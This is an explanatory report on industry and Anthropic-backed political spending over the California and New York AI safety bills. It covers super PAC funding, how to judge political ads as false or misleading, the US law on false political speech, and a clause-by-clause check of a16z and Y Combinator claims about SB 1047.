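# Industry-funded advertising against AI safety bills: what the campaigns claimed and how the claims hold up

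## The bills, the campaigns and who paid for them

AI safety bills are proposed laws that would require AI developers to guard against serious harm. One bill covers models that could help someone build a biological weapon, while another covers chatbots that might encourage a child to self-harm. The best-known US examples came from the California and New York legislatures in 2024 and 2025. AI companies and investors campaigned against them, at first mostly with letters and a website, and by 2026 with millions of dollars of election advertising against one bill's sponsor.

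An industry-funded campaign is political messaging paid for by companies, investors or executives with a financial stake in AI, either directly or through a group they fund. The definition covers campaigns both for and against regulation. The campaigns of 2024 and 2025 mostly opposed the bills, but in 2026 a second network, with backing from the AI developer Anthropic and its staff, spent heavily on candidates who wanted regulation.

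### Three bills and a later law

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 (2024). The bill applied to "covered models", roughly those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* (summer 2024), it would have required developers to take steps against catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or a biological weapons attack, and barred them from releasing a model that still carried an unreasonable risk. The state Senate passed the bill by a wide margin in May 2024, and the Assembly passed an amended version in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

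Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act. The version both houses passed in June 2025 covered companies that had trained a frontier model (one above 10^26 operations) and had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. Those companies would have had to publish a safety protocol, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined that as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on condition of substantial changes.

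AB 1064 (2025), by California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have regulated companion chatbots, AI systems that simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user, regardless of model size. It would have barred companies from offering one to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating and producing sexually explicit exchanges. Both houses passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025.

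By then California already had a frontier-model law. Newsom had signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It is mainly a disclosure law. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that it closely resembles the New York law as Hochul signed it. Both put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Neither prescribes particular tests. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

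### Which text was on the table

A claim about a bill can be accurate in April and wrong in August because the bill has changed. A California bill goes through committees and a floor vote in one house, then through the same steps in the other. Members can amend it at nearly every stage, and each amendment produces a new dated version. If the second house changes the text, the first house must vote again. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not done so for more than four decades, so vetoes are final in practice.

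In New York, the legislature can pass a bill in June and not send it to the governor until December. In the months between, the governor's staff negotiate over it with the legislature. If the two sides reach a deal, the governor signs the bill and the legislature passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes it. From June to December 2025, the RAISE Act had passed the legislature but had not been signed. The version to compare with an ad from those months is therefore the one passed in June, not the law now in force.

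### Lobbying, issue ads and election ads

Lobbying is direct contact with legislators and officials: meetings, testimony, letters of opposition. An issue ad is a paid message to the public about a bill or policy, while an election ad is about a candidate. (A website that supplies voters with a letter to send to their representative sits somewhere between lobbying and an issue ad. Specialists usually call it grassroots lobbying.)

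The distinctions matter mostly for disclosure. Election ads often come from a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of the candidates. A super PAC must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Issue ads often come from a 501(c)(4) group, a "social welfare" non-profit that may campaign on policy and generally need not name its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) applies the common label "dark money" to groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from. The label is hostile, and the Center campaigns for tighter rules, but super PACs do have to disclose more about their donors than 501(c)(4) groups generally do.

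Election ads funded by AI super PACs often don't mention AI at all, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), which analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. A single network funded one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for standing up to Donald Trump's movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

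### The opponents in 2024 and 2025

The most visible opponent of SB 1047 was Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that managed $42 billion at the time. It launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Y Combinator, which funds and trains young startups, organised a letter against the bill, signed by startups. Both firms presented themselves as defenders of small companies, though Transformer pointed out that they also own stakes in OpenAI.

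The trade associations TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress all lobbied against SB 1047. Every major AI company at the time either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to an association that did. That includes Anthropic, which was funding the other side two years later. Membership is weak evidence of a company's view, since a trade group can take a position that some of its members dislike. The companies' own positions were more mixed. An Assembly committee analysis listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, and Meta as having "concerns".

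Transformer's account of the campaign against SB 1047 describes the website, the letters and the lobbying, but doesn't mention paid advertising. It came out before the bill's last weeks in the legislature, so someone may have bought ads later. The documented campaign of 2024 was cheap by later standards and could hardly be called an advertising campaign.

Two other groups were involved in 2025. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023, brings together companies and universities that favour open models, whose trained parameters other people can download and modify. The American Innovators Network named a16z, Y Combinator and three smaller companies (Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph) as partners in its launch statement. There, the network describes itself as an alliance solely for "Little Tech", meaning startups, and complains that "six or so huge companies" dictate policy.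 "Little Tech" is a fair description of the companies the network wants to represent, but it fits a16z, its best-known partner, less well.

### Leading the Future

The funding grew and took a new form when the super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the network had $100 million behind it and would support friendly candidates of both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. It was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Josh Vlasto, one of the two people running Leading the Future, was also a spokesman for Fairshake.

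The network's main policy goal is preemption, a federal rule that would override state AI laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker by the writer Molly White, describes how the network is organized. The lead committee funds Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. Building the Future, a late addition that supports candidates friendly to data centres, began running ads only in mid-October 2026. Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) arm, runs issue campaigns against stricter regulation and does not have to name its donors.

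The super PACs have few large donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna Brockman together gave $25 million. The next largest donations were $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity. OpenAI itself is not among the top donors.

Published figures for the network's total fundraising differ. Leading the Future's first FEC report shows receipts of $50.1 million from August to December 2025. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which works from such reports, shows that the lead committee had raised $75.54 million by the end of March 2026. Citation Needed's most recent total is $80.8 million for the lead committee, Think Big and American Mission combined. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the network announced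 in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Koltai gives $125 million and attributes the figure to FEC filings.

For the super PACs, the lower figures look right. Koltai also reports that the lead committee had paid out about $52 million by early November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the balance after the election at just over $20 million. The total is a little over $72 million, which is close to what the trackers show and well below $125 million. The rest of the $125 million may be pledges, or money that went straight to Build American AI and so never had to appear in an FEC report.

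The network spent $37.6 million of what it raised on ads and other direct support or opposition across 50 races. A little over three-quarters of that supported candidates. It spent $8.2 million against candidates, nearly all of it against Alex Bores.

### Public First Action

The rival network has a similar structure. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that advocates for AI safety and transparency, funds three super PACs: the bipartisan Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, lead the partisan arms, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million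 conservative AI project*, Washington Examiner).

Anthropic is the group's main known funder. It gave $20 million early in 2026, and by November its total had reached $40 million. The first $20 million could not go towards influencing federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. So on paper, Anthropic's corporate money does not pay for the network's election ads. How much the restriction achieves is debatable, since a large gift for policy work frees other donors' money for campaigning.

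Anthropic employees also give to the super PACs personally. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC. Transformer's tracker lists $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, an Anthropic researcher, and several six-figure gifts from other employees. Like a16z, Anthropic has a commercial interest here, and critics have suggested that the rules it favours would benefit its business.

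Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that total at the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. If the group's figure is accurate, about $60 million had come from donors it had not publicly named. The pro-regulation side is no more open about its donors than its opponents are, and arguably less so, because a larger share of its money is in the non-profit.

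That arrangement also makes the two sides hard to compare from FEC reports alone. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) compared Leading the Future's $31.5 million in cash at the end of June with roughly $2 million in the three Public First super PACs, and concluded that the safety groups were far behind. But Carson had said in April that the non-profit alone held more than $50 million. By the end of September it had moved enough money for Jobs and Democracy PAC to report raising $20.74 million, according to Transformer's tracker, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* page shows $8.41 million for the Republican arm.

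### Both sides together

By late September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and non-profits on both sides, according to Campaign Legal Center. Spending on races was lower, at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats for the whole election cycle, according to Stan, citing White's tracker.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, went through the FEC records for The Intercept and found that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, where each party picks its candidate. They spent $21.3 million of that on a single race, supporting or opposing Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for New York's 12th Congressional District. Stan's post-election figures for that race are slightly higher.

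The table sets out the main campaigns over the three bills, including the money spent for and against the RAISE Act's sponsor.

| Date | Bill | Payer | Medium | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | SB 1047 | Andreessen Horowitz | Website with a form letter | Newsom vetoed the bill, 29 September 2024 |
| Mid-2024 | SB 1047 | Y Combinator | Letter from startups | As above |
| 2024 | SB 1047 | TechNet, Chamber of Progress and other trade groups | Lobbying | As above |
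| 2025 | AB 1064 | Technology trade groups | Lobbying and online ads | Newsom vetoed the bill, 13 October 2025 |
| Late 2025 | RAISE Act | AI Alliance | Ads on Facebook and Instagram | Hochul signed the bill with chapter amendments, 19 December 2025 |
| Up to June 2026 | RAISE Act (its sponsor, Bores) | Leading the Future, through Think Big | Election ads against Bores, more than $8.1 million | Bores lost the primary |
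| Up to June 2026 | RAISE Act (its sponsor, Bores) | Public First network | Election ads for Bores, about $15 million | As above |

The outcome column shows what happened after each campaign, which the campaign may not have caused. In the Bores race, the side that spent less got the result it wanted, although the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

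## When a political ad counts as false or misleading, and what the law allows

Ads about a bill usually contain several kinds of statement, and only some of them can be proved false. To see the differences, suppose a state bill applies to any company that has spent more than $50 million on computing power to train an AI model. The company must publish a safety plan, and the state can fine it up to $1 million if it doesn't.

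### Four kinds of statement

A claim about a bill or person is false if it is a statement of fact and you can point to words in the bill or the record that contradict it. For example, "Every app developer in the state will have to publish a safety plan" is false because the bill exempts everyone below $50 million.

A misleading claim is literally true, or at least arguable, but leaves a false impression, usually through what it omits. "Forget one document and the state can fine you $1 million" is accurate if "you" have spent $60 million training a model, but the owner of a bakery with a chatbot on its website will probably think it applies to bakeries. A claim like this is misleading if it would lead an ordinary viewer to believe something that the bill contradicts. Judging that takes some guesswork about viewers, so people will disagree about misleading claims more often than about false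 ones.

A forecast is a prediction of a bill's effects, such as "AI companies will leave the state". The bill's text alone can't prove or refute it, so assessing it requires waiting to see what happens or studying the effects of similar laws. Some forecasts have good evidence and others have none, but a badly supported forecast is still not a false statement about the bill.

"This bill goes too far" is a value judgement, a statement about what is good, bad or worthwhile. Two people could agree on everything the bill says and would do, and still disagree about whether it goes too far.

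Many sentences in real ads mix factual claims with forecasts or opinions. "This bill will bankrupt startups by making them publish safety plans" is a forecast, but it assumes that startups would have to publish plans, which is false for nearly all of them. It makes sense to check that assumption separately. An ad can also describe the $1 million fine accurately and call it outrageous, which is fair criticism even if the tone is hostile.

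### Checking an ad against the bill

Judging whether a political ad is false or misleading starts with its exact words. Small words such as "could" and "up to" often determine the answer, and critics tend to drop them when they paraphrase the ad.

The next step is to find the version of the bill that was current on the day the ad ran. Late amendments to SB 1047, for example, changed when the state could sue. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), earlier versions let the state attorney general sue a company over negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred. The version that passed in August allowed a suit only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. An ad warning that the state could sue before any harm occurred would therefore have been right in July but mostly wrong in September.

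The next step is to read the duty together with the definitions. In the invented bill, the duty might read only "a developer shall publish a safety plan", while the $50 million threshold appears several pages earlier, in the definition of "developer". Someone who reads the duty alone will honestly think it applies to every developer.

The next step is to find the reading most favourable to the ad. The Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li said that SB 1047's "kill switch" requirement would kill open-source AI because developers can't shut down a model that other people have downloaded. A June amendment had limited part of the requirement to copies under the developer's control, but another part still referred to "a covered model" with no such limit. Brookings therefore called this claim ambiguous, though it called other claims misrepresentations. The legislature later added the missing limit,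 which suggests that the drafters also thought the wording needed it.

A claim is false if the text contradicts even the claim's most generous reasonable reading. It is misleading if that reading holds up but most viewers would have understood the ad differently.

A claim can be false without being a lie, because lying requires knowing that the claim is false. An advertiser can get a bill wrong innocently by working from an outdated version or trusting someone else's summary. Evidence of what an advertiser knew seldom becomes public. If a group keeps running an ad after someone has shown it the clause that contradicts the ad, honest error becomes harder to believe, but whether the group lied is a separate question from whether the claim is false.

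### Who does the checking

Many of the "false" verdicts on claims about AI bills come from people who wanted the bills to pass. For example, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, responded publicly to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator on points including whether developers could go to jail for perjury over honest mistakes. He presumably knew the bill as well as anyone, but he was not a neutral judge of its critics.

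Encode, an advocacy group that supported the RAISE Act, published a list of 12 arguments against the bill and labeled every one a "misleading claim". Some concern the bill's contents, and Encode answers those by citing the bill. For instance, it replies to the claim that the bill would burden startups by saying that only developers spending at least $100 million on computing power were covered. But the argument that AI developers would leave New York is a forecast. Encode replies that opponents predicted an exodus over earlier New York laws and it didn't happen, which makes the forecast doubtful but not misleading. Whether the bill could wait until next year is a value judgement, and lawyers could reasonably differ over whether the bill was too vague to comply with.

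A sponsor's rebuttal is still useful because it usually leads to the relevant clause. The verdict should rest on that clause, which opponents can also check. Brookings comes closer to this standard. It leans towards SB 1047 in its commentary, but it cites specific versions of the bill and admits that some objections were sound. Under the 16 May version, for example, a developer could alter someone else's model indefinitely without taking on liability for it.

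Professional fact-checkers have no stake in the bill, and the best known in US politics is PolitiFact. It uses six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, which is for claims that are both inaccurate and ridiculous. Its founding editor, Adair (2013), explained in *Principles of PolitiFact* that it doesn't check opinions and allows some hyperbole. It puts the burden of proof on the speaker and judges a claim by the information available when the speaker made it. A reporter proposes a rating, and three editors decide it by majority vote. WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019) lists the questions they discuss before voting, including whether the statement is literally true and whether it can be read another way.

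An ad can be misleading even when it cites a real vote, as in a case from April 2026. A political action committee claimed that Representative Seth Moulton of Massachusetts "voted with Republicans to thank ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Sherman (2026), in *Pro-Ed Markey ad says Seth Moulton ‘thanked ICE.’*, found that Moulton had voted for a 417-word resolution condemning an antisemitic attack, which contained one sentence thanking ICE. Moulton had since called for overhauling or abolishing the agency. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False. "Misleading" corresponds roughly to PolitiFact's ratings of Half True and Mostly False.

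The scales don't match exactly, because PolitiFact can mark a claim down when the speaker offers no evidence for it, whereas an unsupported claim about a bill can't be called false until somebody finds text that contradicts it. PolitiFact also rates claims about where a politician stands, for which a single vote may be poor evidence. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that PolitiFact gave a False rating to an ad saying that the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico "supported" public funding of sex-change surgery for young children. The ad relied on his vote against a bill banning such procedures, but he had also backed an amendment that would have limited the bill to a ban on surgery for minors.

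No professional fact-checker appears to have rated an ad about an AI safety bill, though a rating by a local newsroom would be easy to miss. PolitiFact's *Artificial intelligence* page lists 77 checks, but its stated purpose is to document AI-generated fakes. In June 2025 PolitiFact published an explainer, which Poynter (2025) reprinted, on a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. It quoted Senator Ted Cruz's prediction that a "50-state patchwork" of laws would lose America the AI race to China, and a researcher who disagreed. PolitiFact rated neither statement, which is a reasonable way to treat a forecast.

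The closest thing to a rating was for a claim about campaign funding. Media Bias Fact Check (2026) lists a False verdict from July on Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed's claim that "Big AI" super PACs were funding a rival, Haley Stevens. The main AI super PACs had spent nothing in that primary.

### The constitutional protection of false political speech

In the United States, a false statement in a political ad is usually legal. The leading case, *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), involved a lie told at a public meeting rather than in an ad. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed in 2007 that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. The federal government prosecuted him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made such claims a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three.

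Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the six, said that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. False speech that the law can punish, such as fraud and defamation, involves some harm besides the falsehood. Kennedy wrote that the ordinary remedy for a lie is for other people to tell the truth. That happened in this case, when the press reported the lie and a fellow board member called on Alvarez to resign.

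Justice Stephen Breyer, with Justice Elena Kagan, reached the same result but would have allowed a narrower law, such as one that required proof of specific harm. Breyer thought a false statement in politics was more likely to change what people do, but that prosecuting it was also more dangerous, because a prosecution could swing an election and officials could choose whom to prosecute. Neither opinion had a majority, so the exact test is open to argument. But even the dissenters accepted that in broad areas, punishing supposed falsehoods would endanger true speech.

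*Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* raised the question for campaign ads, and its facts resemble a dispute over a bill. In 2010 the anti-abortion group SBA List accused Congressman Steve Driehaus of Ohio of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act, the national health insurance law. At the time, Ohio law made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly publish a false statement about a candidate in campaign material. First offenders risked six months in prison or a $5,000 fine. Driehaus complained to the state elections commission, a commission panel found probable cause of a violation, and SBA List sued.

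The Supreme Court's unanimous 2014 ruling decided only that the group's challenge could go ahead, according to SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* page. A trial court then struck down Ohio's law, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. In *Susan List, et al v. Steven Driehaus, et al*, Chief Judge Cole (2016) accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections but found the law badly designed for protecting them. The commission's final ruling might come after the vote, while a preliminary finding could damage a campaign that had done nothing wrong. Nobody screened out frivolous complaints before a hearing. The law also covered trivial lies, such as one about a candidate's shoe size, and the state could pursue the company that put up a billboard as well as the group that wrote its message.

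Cole also cited decisions against similar laws in Minnesota, Massachusetts and Washington state. The Sixth Circuit covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, so courts in California and New York don't have to follow its ruling, though they do have to follow *Alvarez*. Ohio's law covered only statements about candidates, so it would not have applied to an ad that misdescribed a bill without naming a candidate.

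### Lawsuits, consumer rules and television stations

Defamation is the exception that matters most for political ads, but it protects reputations, so a bill's sponsor can sue only over statements about the sponsor, not over false claims about the bill. For example, City & State (2026) reported that Alex Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter alleging "false and defamatory statements". That dispute was about Bores's past work for the data company Palantir, not the contents of the RAISE Act.

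A public official who sues must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and has little to do with ill will.

Driehaus also tried a defamation claim and lost in 2015. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, the appeals court declined to rule out that a false claim about a politician's mainstream policy position could be defamation. But it found that SBA List's statements had some truth in them or were at least open to differing interpretations, which was enough to make them "not false" in law. It also found no evidence that the group, which firmly believed that the health law paid for abortions, knew the statements were false. A bill's sponsor could therefore have a good case, based on the bill's text, that an ad is false and still lose in court.

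Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives customers about a product, but its advertising rules don't apply to political ads, according to the Denver television station 9News. In his *Alvarez* opinion, Kennedy accepted that the government may restrict false claims that people make to obtain money or other valuable things. But the sponsor of an ad against a bill asks people to vote or call a legislator, and the law treats the ad as political speech even when the bill's failure would save the sponsor a great deal of money.

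The federal Communications Act forbids television stations to censor a candidate's own ad and requires them to give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime. Stations therefore aren't liable for defamation in candidates' ads. They can refuse ads from super PACs and issue groups, which have no such right to airtime. If a station runs a defamatory ad from one of these groups, the victim may be able to sue the station as well as the group. This is why a candidate's lawyers often write to stations as well as to the group behind an ad. These broadcasting rules don't cover online platforms, which set their own policies on political ads.

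### Should the law go further?

True speech, Kennedy's remedy for false speech, works only if someone supplies it and the same audience hears it. 9News admits that political ads air more often than the "Truth Tests" it runs to correct them. A bill's supporters may have no advertising budget, although Bores's backers outspent the other side. False statements about bills are also arguably safer to regulate than most. Breyer thought that restricting false statements about "easily verifiable facts" carried less risk of suppressing valuable ideas, and a bill's text is a public document. A law could cover only knowing falsehoods about what a bill says, and impose civil fines.

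But bill texts are often harder to interpret than that argument assumes. Brookings could not settle the "kill switch" claim from the bill's wording, and Driehaus and SBA List disagreed for years about a published statute. A regulator would also be part of the government whose bill the ad attacked. SBA List told the trial court that it claimed no right to lie, only a right not to have the government judge the truth of its political statements. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio (2014) wrote that "lies have no place in the political arena" but ruled for SBA List.

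A legislature can also amend or pass a bill within weeks, long before anyone could rule carefully on an ad about it. Either side could use complaints to attack its opponents, as Cole found some candidates in Ohio had done. A group willing to label 12 opposing arguments misleading could presumably file a complaint about each.

For issue ads, these objections seem to outweigh the case for a ban. Breyer suggested a milder remedy for false medal claims, an accurate public register of military awards. Legislatures already provide something similar for bills by publishing each dated version, though few people who see a 30-second ad will read one.

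Congress has mostly considered narrower rules. In July 2026 Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced the AI Ads Act. It would prohibit using AI-generated content to fraudulently misrepresent candidates or political committees, according to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026). The act would not cover a human narrator reading a false description of a bill.

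## The claims that developers must prove safety, could be jailed and could not release open models

In June 2024 Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of SB 1047's two best-known opponents, told its audience that AI developers would have to prove their models could never be used for catastrophic harm. Y Combinator, the other, warned that month that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Both predicted dire results for open models, and much of that argument was about the bill's "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

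LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists new versions of the bill on 5 June and 20 June, and three more between July and the final vote. A16z published its claim on 19 June and Y Combinator published its letter on 21 June, so they were criticising different texts.

A16z made more specific claims about the bill's contents on its podcast and in its letters than on its campaign website, stopsb1047.com. Transformer quoted the website's warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", which is a forecast and therefore hard to check.

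### Proving that a model can't be used for harm

Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), an edited podcast conversation on the firm's site, that under the bill, developers had to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for any hazardous capability it defined. He asked how a developer could "prove a negative" and called the standard impossible to meet. In the bill, a hazardous capability meant the capacity to help someone cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

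*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes a similar complaint from a16z, that developers would have to "certify that their AI models cannot be used to cause harm". Brookings found the same idea in a letter from Caltech researchers, who called the required confidence "virtually impossible".

When Midha's remarks appeared, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 5 June, gave developers two routes. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption", which lifted most of the bill's duties, by providing "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. A developer who couldn't do that could still train the model under a written safety protocol, which had to provide reasonable assurance either that the model would have no hazardous capability or that the developer's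 safeguards would be enough to guard against critical harm. So the bill allowed for models that somebody could misuse. Under its definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty."

Earlier versions of the bill were closer to Midha's claim. Until 5 June, a developer who wanted the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability. Lovely's objection in *Lies and deception*, a piece written with Transformer, that the bill had "only ever asked for" reasonable assurance therefore isn't quite right. But an outdated copy of the bill doesn't explain Midha's mistake, because the same conversation discusses the $100 million cost threshold, which the legislature added in the same amendment as the definition.

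The California Chamber of Commerce rightly complained that developers had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, when there was nothing to test. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the arrangement confusing in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, and the committee's amendments abolished the exemption two days later. But the Chamber had also argued that the rule stopped developers "from training frontier models altogether", which doesn't follow because the exemption was optional.

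State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, wrote a long public letter to both firms on 1 July but didn't address the "prove" claim. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to him on 2 August in a letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. By then the firm had changed its argument about the standard of proof, complaining that "reasonable assurance" was vague because the bill's only guidance was that the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty. This is a decent criticism, but it relies on the sentence that contradicts what Midha had said in June.

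Brookings gives the vagueness argument some support. "Reasonable assurance" had less legal history behind it than "reasonable care", which replaced it in August and which courts have applied for hundreds of years. Opponents could fairly have said that nobody knew how much assurance a court would require. But a16z said in June that developers had to prove misuse impossible, which was false, and the words "can't possibly" leave little room for a more generous reading.

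### Jail for failing to anticipate misuse

Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) broke the news of Y Combinator's letter on 21 June. More than 140 companies had signed it, in fields including healthcare and finance, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter's main argument was that the people who misuse a model should be responsible for that misuse. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) quoted the most contentious passage, in which Y Combinator wrote that the bill's penalty of perjury threatened "AI software developers", who "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

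The bill did mention perjury. Under the 20 June amendments, the developer of a covered model had to send the state a certification every year, signed under penalty of perjury by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The officer had to certify that the company was complying with the bill's safety duties. The certification also had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause, assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and explain how the officer had checked all this. An ordinary programmer would not have signed one. (In the bill, a "developer" was whoever trained the model, in practice a company. Many readers of the phrase "AI software developers" would have pictured someone writing code.)

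Laid out in full, Y Combinator's argument needs five steps:

1. A senior officer must sign a certification about the model's risks.
2. The officer signs it under penalty of perjury.
3. Nobody can foresee every misuse, so some certifications will turn out to be wrong.
4. An officer whose certification turns out to be wrong has committed perjury.
5. People who commit perjury can go to jail.

If all five were true, an officer could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse. The mistake is in step 4, which the passage assumes but doesn't state. Brookings explains that to convict someone of perjury in California, a prosecutor must show that the person willfully stated as true something they knew was false.

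Perjury depends on what the officer believed when signing, not on whether anyone later misuses the model. Suppose an officer swears that tests found no sign that a model could help anyone attack a power grid, and a year later somebody uses it to attack one. If the officer believed the results, there was no perjury, however poor the tests were. If the officer had seen results showing that the model could help and swore the opposite, that was perjury even if nobody ever misused the model.

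Wiener made the same point in his letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He called the jail claim "categorically false" and a "scare tactic". "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and neither are incorrect predictions about a model's performance.

The 5 June version of the bill had a clause protecting developers who made a "good faith error" about the exemption, and later amendments removed both. A careful opponent might still have found this worrying, but the clause only settled whether such a developer had complied with the bill. Perjury requires knowing that the statement is false, with or without such a clause.

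Chamber of Progress, a trade association lobbying against the bill, defended a version of the jail claim in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It imagined a criminal who writes his own malicious code and has an AI model draft the email that delivers it. The association argued that the model's developer "might be investigated for perjury", and compared this to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang. That comparison would fit a law that punished companies for crimes committed with their products. Perjury is closer to a Ford executive swearing that the Mustang's brakes had passed a test he knew they had failed. The association was right about the stakes, since perjury in California carries up to four years in prison.

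Other opponents described the provision accurately. In its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), the National Venture Capital Association listed "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities" among the bill's harsh penalties. The introduction to a16z's conversation with Midha uses almost the same wording. Both descriptions are correct if "misrepresenting" means lying.

Later in that conversation, a16z's interviewer told Midha that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". Wiener called this misleading, in part because a16z hadn't mentioned that only people who lied to the government could face criminal liability. The interviewer's statement is true on its own, but Midha's answer made it more misleading. He described both kinds of liability as applying "when downstream users do something bad", which is wrong about criminal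 liability and is the same mistake Y Combinator made.

### Andreessen Horowitz's reply on perjury

The best answer to Wiener on perjury came in a16z's letter of 2 August. The firm accepted that he was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that the precise test was "willfulness", meaning a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts in question.

Wiener had compared the certification to a driver's licence application or a tax return. A licence applicant swears to details like a name and address, but under SB 1047 an officer would have sworn to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that hadn't happened and to the chance that a safety protocol would fail to prevent them. a16z argued that officers would have to judge which risks to include and could face prosecution for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". The firm knew of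 no earlier law that had made software developers certify the risks of their products under penalty of perjury, even before the products went on sale.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, raised a related worry in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He pointed out that some developers would need protections against misuse that were "appropriate in light of the risks". Leading researchers disagree about what those protections would be. Ng asked how a team was supposed to work this out and then declare, under penalty of perjury, that it had complied.

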